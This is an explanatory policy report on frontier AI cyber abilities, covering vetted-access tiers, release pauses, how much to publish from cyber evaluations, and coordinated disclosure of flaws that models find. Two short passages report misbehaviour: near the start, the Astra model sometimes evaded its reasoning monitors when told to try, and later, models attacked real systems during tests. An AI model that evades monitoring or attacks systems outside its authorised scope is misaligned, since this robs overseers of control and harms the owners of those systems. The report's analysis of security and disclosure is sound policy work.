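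OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The release was consistent with the company's framework, which requires stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical but does not ban its release. But OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and outsiders had only two days between the confirmed rating and the launch. OpenAI published the full system card with the model, so outsiders could not challenge the details before the release. One weakness OpenAI disclosed that day was that Astra, when told to try, sometimes evaded the reasoning monitors on which the release partly relied.

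The public version of Astra had the full safeguards, which OpenAI expected to slow or stop some legitimate work. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for advanced cyber work. Fortune reported that the group included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

### How vetted access works

OpenAI and Anthropic both now run permanent access schemes for security workers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how, in April, OpenAI was letting verified users apply for different levels of access, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI reorganised its scheme in August as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, after many defenders complained of high refusal rates. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber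 Verification Program with three tiers and moved Glasswing members into the highest.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 users |
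| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 users; review involves the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Reviewing code, studying malware, checking patches | Newest models keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

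The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual applying to Anthropic for Defense Access needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back within two days. A security firm that wants Red Team Access must supply evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide these cases within two weeks but is currently taking longer.

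Vetting a user doesn't help if a criminal steals the account. Anthropic therefore requires extra login protection and makes organisations replace their API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in the Defense tier. The higher tiers also require background checks and control over the computers staff use.

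Approval reduces refusals but doesn't remove them. Anthropic still bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. Approved OpenAI users also have to switch Daybreak on, because it is off by default. Neither company automatically lets customers build their special access into products for others. Anthropic reviews each such service separately, and OpenAI directs companies to a partner programme.

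By the end of November, the two companies had partly reversed their positions on access for independent researchers. Every Anthropic tier included Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher with Defense Access could use a model from the restricted line, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI had said in September that it would extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue, but Blue approval now leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place unless the user belongs to an organisation that also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, which individuals can't apply for, so independent researchers are largely limited to reduced refusals on OpenAI's less capable models.

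### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. His reason was that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some launches had already been delayed. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

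Some coverage confused the pause on general release with another decision announced the same day. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The training delay is provisionally set to end in January, while the pause on general release has no end date and will last until the filters improve.

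The pause applies to new models for the general public. Existing models remain on sale, and Anthropic promises approved users access to new models as they are released through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic has therefore partly returned to its position in April, when only selected users could use its strongest model.

In June, Anthropic had defended Fable 5's safeguards as so strong that many users found them too broad. It could still reasonably decide that more capable models need better safeguards, since each successful jailbreak would do more harm. But outsiders can't judge that decision without knowing what standard the filters failed to meet. If Anthropic published the test and the required score before the filters passed, outsiders could check that it hadn't lowered the standard to launch a product.

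### Defenders left outside

Restricting a model leaves most defenders without it. A small company or a volunteer maintainer may face an attacker with a comparable tool while their own requests are refused. The choice of Glasswing's launch partners made this worse, because they included large technology companies and banks that already had some of the best security teams in the world.

Anthropic can answer that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people who never use the model. This argument is strong for flaws in browsers and operating systems, but such fixes do little for a hospital whose network is badly configured. To help outsiders directly, the company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic's public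 models can already find many flaws, and more searching might not help some maintainers, who asked the company to slow its reports because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

Restricting access may also help only briefly. In its May update, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had already matched that model on AISI's expert tasks, though not at exploiting browser flaws. Riegler and colleagues consider restricting access necessary but not sufficient, because attackers can build capable systems around weaker models.

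Amodei defended the delay in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. According to a Chinese account of his reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he was counting from February, when the company finished training a Mythos-class model, to the public release in June. He argued that the delay gave companies time to strengthen their systems. The voluntary part of the delay was probably shorter than four months, since any new model needs some testing before release. Even a few weeks can help a browser maker that can send a patch to most of its users, but the benefit is much smaller for software that people rarely update.

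### Who chooses, and who profits

Selective access gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios calls them "kingmakers" because a security vendor with the best model may be able to build products its rivals can't. Anthropic also had commercial ties to some of the partners it chose. Launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

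There is a good practical case for that choice because these companies maintain software that billions of people use. Published criteria have since made the process fairer, though both developers still make the final decision and OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually run such work. That would be better than leaving the choice to a government alone. When the US government took control of access in June, its order excluded every foreign defender, including those protecting systems in allied countries.

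A developer may also profit from calling its model dangerous, because the warning advertises the model's power and the developer can charge more for restricted access. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, two and a half times the launch price of Fable 5. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its November delay, but Nolan also reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, so the announcement may not explain the whole rise.

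Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The amount is hard to check because nobody knows what the company would have earned from an earlier release. The evidence that the warnings were justified is better, and comes from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra, but a company can still benefit from a justified warning. Outside tests of a model's abilities also can't show whether its developer kept it restricted for longer than safety required.

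## Deciding how much to publish about a model's abilities

A developer can withhold a model from most people and still publish a lot about it. OpenAI released information about Astra in stages, starting with a warning that gave no scores and ending with a full system card. Even the card left out the names of the products Astra had broken into and the details of how the attacks worked.

### Levels of detail

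The table runs from the least revealing choice to the most revealing.

| What the developer publishes | What defenders gain | What other researchers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict, such as "High" | A general warning | Little they can check | A hint about which model is worth getting |
| Aggregate scores | A sense of which skills are improving, and how fast | Comparisons between models, if the conditions match | A better idea of which model suits which job |
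| Task descriptions | Clues about which systems to protect first | A way to judge whether the test measures the right thing | Ideas about promising targets |
| Transcripts | Signs of an attack to watch for | Evidence of cheating, luck or giving up early | Worked examples of how to direct a model |
| Runnable benchmark | A tool for testing their own defences | The ability to repeat the test | A place to practise and improve |
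| Working exploits | Proof that a flaw is serious, and a way to test the patch | Full confirmation of the result | A ready-made attack on anyone who hasn't installed the patch |

The order is only approximate, because the target matters as much as the format. A transcript of an attack on an invented company may be safe to publish, but a transcript of a successful attack on a real phone contains the exploit.

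More detail can also change what a reader concludes. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than an older model, and only the transcripts showed that it had often given up early. A single score may not show how much computing the model needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance at several levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see whether more effort still improved results. An attacker can use the same plot to decide how much computing to buy, but anyone with access to the model could learn that by experimenting.

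Some useful information barely helps attackers, such as a description of the attacker a test is meant to represent. Zhang proposes that developers write this description before they run the test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. It would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If developers published it, readers could check whether the test matched the threat, and developers would find it harder to redefine the threat after seeing the scores.

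### The case for publishing

The oldest arguments for openness come from computer security. In the 1990s, many researchers who found software flaws posted the full details on public mailing lists, partly because companies often ignored private reports. This practice, called full disclosure, warned customers and gave companies a strong reason to write a patch. Most researchers now tell the company first but still tend to publish eventually.

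Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's explanation of why openness suits software. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and publicizing them prompts programmers to fix the code. An army gains much less by publishing the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

A report on a model's abilities can warn defenders without describing specific flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a working exploit. A company that reads this has good reason to install patches faster, whichever program the engineers chose.

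Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. While testing its models on SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark of 183 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browser engines, OpenAI discovered that the public grading software could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI wrote a better check and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

Lawmakers also need information that aggregate scores often don't provide. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests, the office of US Representative Casar asked for the task prompts and for what the models' reasoning showed. It also asked which models and dates the company's search had covered, and whether there were any incidents beyond the three it had announced. The last question was fair, because Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident. But a company can answer lawmakers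 privately, so their needs don't always justify publishing the information.

Finally, attackers have their own reasons to develop these tools. The SCONE-bench paper uses this argument to justify releasing the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers, the random-input testing tools that OSS-Fuzz uses, as a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Anthropic's team expects language models to follow the same course eventually, but accepts that attackers could have the advantage at first.

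### The case for holding back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced much of the vocabulary for the opposing case in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished several ways this can happen. Specific data, such as a working exploit, may be dangerous. A general idea may be enough for someone to cause harm if they can work out the details. Drawing attention to information can also increase the danger, even if it is already public.

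Published exploits save attackers a lot of work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra spent 41 hours in total building an attack on the official release of a browser. Someone with a copy of that attack would save this time, and someone without a model as capable as Astra might never have been able to build it.

The risk of drawing attackers' attention to a technique is easier to overlook. Attackers have limited time, and a report that a neglected approach works unusually well helps them decide what to try. The fact that everything in a report was already available therefore does not fully justify publishing it.

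A flaw is much less useful to attackers once people have installed the patch, but a good search method keeps working on new software and with other models. In April, Anthropic withheld almost all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found but described in outline how its team had organised the search. The method was simple enough that competent attackers would probably have thought of it, so describing it added little risk, but a more inventive method would deserve more caution.

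Publishing test tasks can also make the test less reliable, because later models may be trained on them. To avoid this, SRE-Bench uses 262 tasks built from 19 privately developed programs, but outsiders then have to trust that the private tasks are fair. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing a few examples and keeping the rest private, or by releasing the full set once it no longer relies on the test.

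A developer also gains publicity from an alarming result, so its willingness to publish is poor evidence that publication serves the public.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The AI field had its first big argument about these questions in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing passages of text, but withheld the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. Over the next nine months, it released the model in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest.

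OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. When a security researcher delays publishing a flaw, the software's maker can use the time to write a patch. With GPT-2, platforms and researchers could study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text, but nobody could write a patch that would fully protect the public from it.

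OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while delays in disclosing software flaws were often only about a month. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it thought defenders needed to study what an attacker might do. The team published the code at once and later released the full model.

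Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, changed his argument for openness during the debate. He first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they posed dangers, but argued that this was a reason for more openness, since researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

When OpenAI released the largest version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not settle the argument, because the delay may have helped, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need one. The Brown replication is also weaker evidence than it seems, because students at a leading university are not typical of the people who write fake reviews.

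### When attackers would have managed anyway

The Brown students' argument depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession: attackers would have obtained the information without the publication, perhaps by working it out themselves or getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this reduces the harm from publishing, but they show that several things must be true before it removes the harm.

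The claim that attackers could already get a result themselves supports publishing it only if the claim is true of attackers in general, not only the best. A state intelligence agency may be able to reproduce almost any result, but most criminals can't. Attackers must also be able to get the same thing the researchers would publish, including the idea behind it, because someone who could rebuild a tool from a paper might never have had that idea.

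The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 100 people want to attack a system. Ten of them could build the tool they need without help, 30 could build it from a published description, and 60 couldn't build it at all. Publishing the description raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 40. Publishing an easy-to-use tool might raise it to nearly 100.

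Timing also matters, because if attackers would have made the discovery six months later, publishing it gives defenders six months less to prepare.

Researchers sometimes justify publishing by arguing that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse. This rule is demanding for a single company, whose restraint may achieve nothing if a rival publishes a week later. It is more practical when only a few labs have comparable models and can agree on a policy in advance.

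Publication likewise helps defenders only if they wouldn't otherwise have the information. A browser maker with its own AI researchers may learn little from a lab's report, while a hospital's two-person IT department may learn a lot but lack the time to act on it.

By these standards, the argument is fairly strong for SCONE-bench and for the scores of a public model, which attackers can test for themselves. They can't test a restricted model, so its scores give them new information. But they can't do much with that information until they get access to that model or one like it. The argument is weakest for a new method of getting better results from models that criminals already have.

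### Why lessons from software flaws may not carry over

Full disclosure works well for software because its flaws are unusually easy to fix. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update can deliver it to users.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about locks. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such a discovery was normal, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack.

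Misuse of AI, they argue, is often more like the lock problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can adapt. The Grover team found that once its detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

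In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out benefits unrelated to misuse, such as scientific progress and public oversight of labs, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy. They were also writing mainly about AI that imitates people, which is a different case from a model that attacks software.

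The results of cyber evaluations reveal both specific software flaws and a model's ability to find more. The flaws are ordinary ones, so the argument for publishing them after a patch still applies. But no patch removes the model's ability to find the next flaw, so defenders can only respond with broad measures, such as updating faster, replacing old systems and watching their networks more closely.

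To start on those measures, defenders need to know how capable the model is, but they rarely need to know how the testers got its best performance. Developers therefore have good reason to publish results freely and be cautious about publishing methods. But outside researchers need the methods to check the results, so a developer that withholds the methods from the public should show them to independent reviewers.

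### What recent system cards give and withhold

OpenAI's card for Astra mostly follows this division. OpenAI explains what each benchmark gives the model and what counts as success, and reports many results as counts. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI also reports results from Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges based on software similar to what its own systems use. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. The company says how many targets of each type Astra broke, but it doesn't name the software because all but one of the flaws are zero-days.

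The same caution makes the expert-led tests hard to check. OpenAI withholds the products' names and configurations, so outsiders can't repeat some of the most important tests behind the Critical rating. It did disclose a mistake in one test. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI was right to include the mistake, since readers can now judge both results.

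Scores from different cards also may not be directly comparable. OpenAI slightly changed how it ran and scored ExploitBench after the GPT-5.6 card, which raised scores a little. The Astra card begins with a dated list of changes, so readers can see later corrections. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a health test because it had set the test up incorrectly.

Anthropic uses several of the same benchmarks. In its card for Mythos 5.1, it reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and its own Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests. Its card for Opus 5 covers these four, plus Irregular's CyScenarioBench and outside tests by AISI. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Reporting the two skills separately is more useful to a defender than a single overall rating, because it distinguishes a model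 that mostly produces bug reports from one that can produce attacks.

Anthropic published detailed technical descriptions of several patched flaws that it had found with Mythos Preview. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it could discuss those only in general terms. Carlini and colleagues admit that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints that will later let readers confirm which documents the company already had.

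Google has sometimes given a more graded answer than yes or no. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for cyber ability but not Cyber uplift level 1 itself. Readers could learn from this that a later version might reach that level, which they would not learn from a plain "no". Google DeepMind's researchers have also published scores while keeping their hacking challenges private.

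### What the law requires

Governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks, as Zhang notes, and have left the choice of technical safeguards to developers. The main rules in California and the EU require summaries rather than full test results.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

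The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits cyber misuse poorly. It covers a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight and that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helps a skilled criminal carry out the same attack might fall outside the definition, because a person is in charge.

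Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The code lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. They also have to publish a summary, but only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

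Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish test tasks, transcripts or exploits. A company could probably comply by publishing a much shorter account of its cyber tests than OpenAI gave for Astra. An advantage of the EU's approach is that a regulator sees more than the public does and can compare the summary with the evidence.

### Who checks the redactions

Readers usually can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text that would not benefit the public enough if published. The company showed all the removed text to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

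A later review shows what this kind of access can achieve, although it concerned automated research rather than cyber attacks. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 believed the model met a certain threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR knew this only because Anthropic had told it privately, and it expected the company to correct its report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence because it found the report's own evidence inadequate.

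Anthropic had the right to redact or veto that review. It had the same right over a METR review of its August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It redacted neither. Outsiders would normally find it hard to notice a veto, but Anthropic let METR announce the earlier review while it was under way, so people could have asked what happened to it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

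### Sharing findings privately

Some findings are too dangerous to publish but useful to other developers, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the forum's members signed in March 2025 to exchange such information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern". The forum's *Progress Update* includes offensive cyber attacks among these capabilities and reports that members have shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety procedures.

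Developers can also brief governments before they are ready to publish. A briefing might cover a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from a company's own testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). These briefings are voluntary and can be informal, which makes it easier for a company to raise a concern it is not yet sure about.

The forum is small, however. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms. Chinese labs and smaller open-weight developers such as Reflection AI are not members, although they may face the same jailbreaks. Private sharing also does little for the volunteers who maintain public software, and outsiders have to rely on the forum's own claim that this sharing works.

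### Questions to ask before release

A reviewer can put these questions to the people who want to publish:

- Who will do something differently because of this detail, and do they have the time and money to do it?
- If the report describes a software flaw, how many users have installed the patch?
- Which attackers could use this information but could not have produced it themselves?
- Would the testing method also improve models that criminals can already download?
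- Does the developer still need these tasks to test its next model? If so, would a few examples be enough?
- Can readers see the number of attempts, the computing effort, the state of the safeguards and any mistakes in the set-up?
- Who outside the company has seen the material it is withholding, and may they object in public?
- When will the reason for withholding it end, and who is responsible for publishing it then?
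- Would the company have published the same amount of detail if the result had made its model look weak or its safeguards look poor?

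## Reporting the software flaws that testing finds

When an AI developer's tests uncover a zero-day, somebody else usually has to fix it. The developer reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, allows time for a patch and publishes the details later. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### From discovery to publication

The process has five steps:

1. Reproduce the flaw. A person repeats what the model did and checks that the program really fails in that way.
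2. Rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, according to what an attacker could gain and how easily.
3. Report it privately to the maker, with instructions for reproducing it and, if possible, a suggested patch.
4. Wait while the maker writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. Publish the flaw, often under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and six outside security firms share the early steps of reporting flaws in open-source software. They reproduce each flaw, rate it again, check whether a fix already exists and write the report. In May 2026, the company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

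### How long to wait

Without a deadline for fixing a flaw, a software maker can leave its customers exposed for years. If the deadline is too short, the finder may publish details that help attackers before a fix is available. Many researchers settled on about 90 days, and Anthropic originally did the same. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced shorter limits in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

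| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time before Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator if the maker doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 1 February 2027. The maker has until 3 March, instead of 2 May under the old policy. If it releases a patch on 15 February, Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details on 17 March.

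These limits are targets. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic can adjust the deadline for an unusually complex fix. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high therefore gets 15 more days to fix it, which is a small incentive to choose the lower rating.

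Anthropic shortened the limits because models can now help write patches, and because different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Secrecy protects users for less time if attackers are likely to find a flaw themselves.

A year and a half earlier, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had instead left timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. OpenAI also reports flaws privately first. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* lets it go public if the maker agrees, if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maker doesn't reply or fails to act with "appropriate diligence". Open-ended timelines put less pressure on overworked volunteers, but they leave OpenAI to decide what counts as diligence, and slow makers have no deadline.

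A case involving PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, supports both companies' reasoning. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, which another company, Wiz, discovered independently. Anthropic worries about this kind of rediscovery. But OpenAI and its partners spent two months coordinating the response and preparing protections before disclosure, which is longer than Anthropic's new limit even with a 14-day extension. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn on the experience to write a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

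Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, is also moving to a 30-day deadline, but more slowly. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets the deadline at 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Software makers had warned the team that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws. They also said it could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more serious ones, or lead some of them to decide the deadline was impossible and not try to meet it.

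Silvanovich disagrees with two features of Anthropic's policy. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. It has also dropped the extra wait after a patch. Attackers can now use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and find the flaw almost immediately, so withholding the details may give users a false sense of safety. This argument is strong for skilled attackers, but Anthropic's 30-day wait may still slow down those who need a written explanation.

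### Proving what a company knew

Anthropic publishes hash commitments, or digital fingerprints, for flaws it is keeping secret. They rely on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters.

If the document is the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the common hash function SHA-256 turns it into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a result that begins ef537f25 and has no visible connection to the first.

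Suppose someone publishes the first string today and reveals the sentence in March. Anyone can then put the sentence through the same function and compare the result with the published string. If they match, the sentence existed when the string was published and hasn't changed since, because finding a second document with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Before March, readers can't work backwards from the string to the sentence. They could guess a sentence this famous and check it, but a technical report is far too long and detailed to guess.

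Anthropic's public ledger uses a longer hash for each flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hash is computed from a document that includes the flaw's location, its severity ratings and the steps for reproducing it. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the document and check it against the hash.

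A matching hash shows that the document existed by the day the hash appeared in public. It doesn't prove that Anthropic found the flaw first, or that the flaw is real or severe, since a mistaken report has a valid hash too. The date on the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash, so the hash doesn't confirm it.

Someone could also abuse hash commitments by committing to a hundred guesses and revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, even when it withdraws the finding.

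### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table shows the figures for 2 November 2026 from its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
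| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | 63% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of all reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of all reports |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, but only 1,862 of them after outside review. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Because the 5,087 reported flaws did not all come from the 6,009 confirmed ones, dividing the first number by the second, which gives 85%, does not show the share of confirmed flaws that Anthropic reported.

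The 94.2% confirmation rate therefore doesn't apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. It is also weak evidence about the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, especially since Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first.

The 12% patch rate is low partly because many of the reports were new. The ledger listed 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in early September and 4,866 in November, so more than half of the November entries were added within about two months. Many of the maintainers were probably still within their 90 days. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, so patches are easy to miss. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that the low number also reflected a real problem, since it was adding reports to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

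The backlog has grown since then. Between late May and early November, the number of candidates rose by about 14,900 and the number of reports by about 3,500, so there were more than four new candidates for each new report. The disclosure deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so no deadline covers a flaw waiting in the backlog. Such a flaw is also a danger if other people's models are likely to find it.

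### VulnCheck's criticisms

The most persistent critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic for comment for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had no reply by publication. Anthropic's definitions resolve some of the criticisms.

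The figure of 217 makes the results look worse than they are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the numbers, points out that the figure counts only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. The site's founder runs a smaller AI bug-finding project of his own. Most of the 37,966 candidate flaws never reached a maintainer, so maintainers couldn't fix them. The fairer comparison is 629 patches out of 5,087 reports, which is still not impressive.

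VulnCheck also asks how the confirmation rate could rise to 94.2% when the ledger marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the flaw is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. The rate therefore measures how often the models' findings were real flaws, whether or not they were new and useful to maintainers.

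In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a flaw that matches another of its own findings, and marks flaws that other people already knew about as withdrawn. The jump in duplicates from two in September to more than 1,600 is therefore evidence that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly. Garrity instead takes it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), has better evidence that waiting has a downside. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

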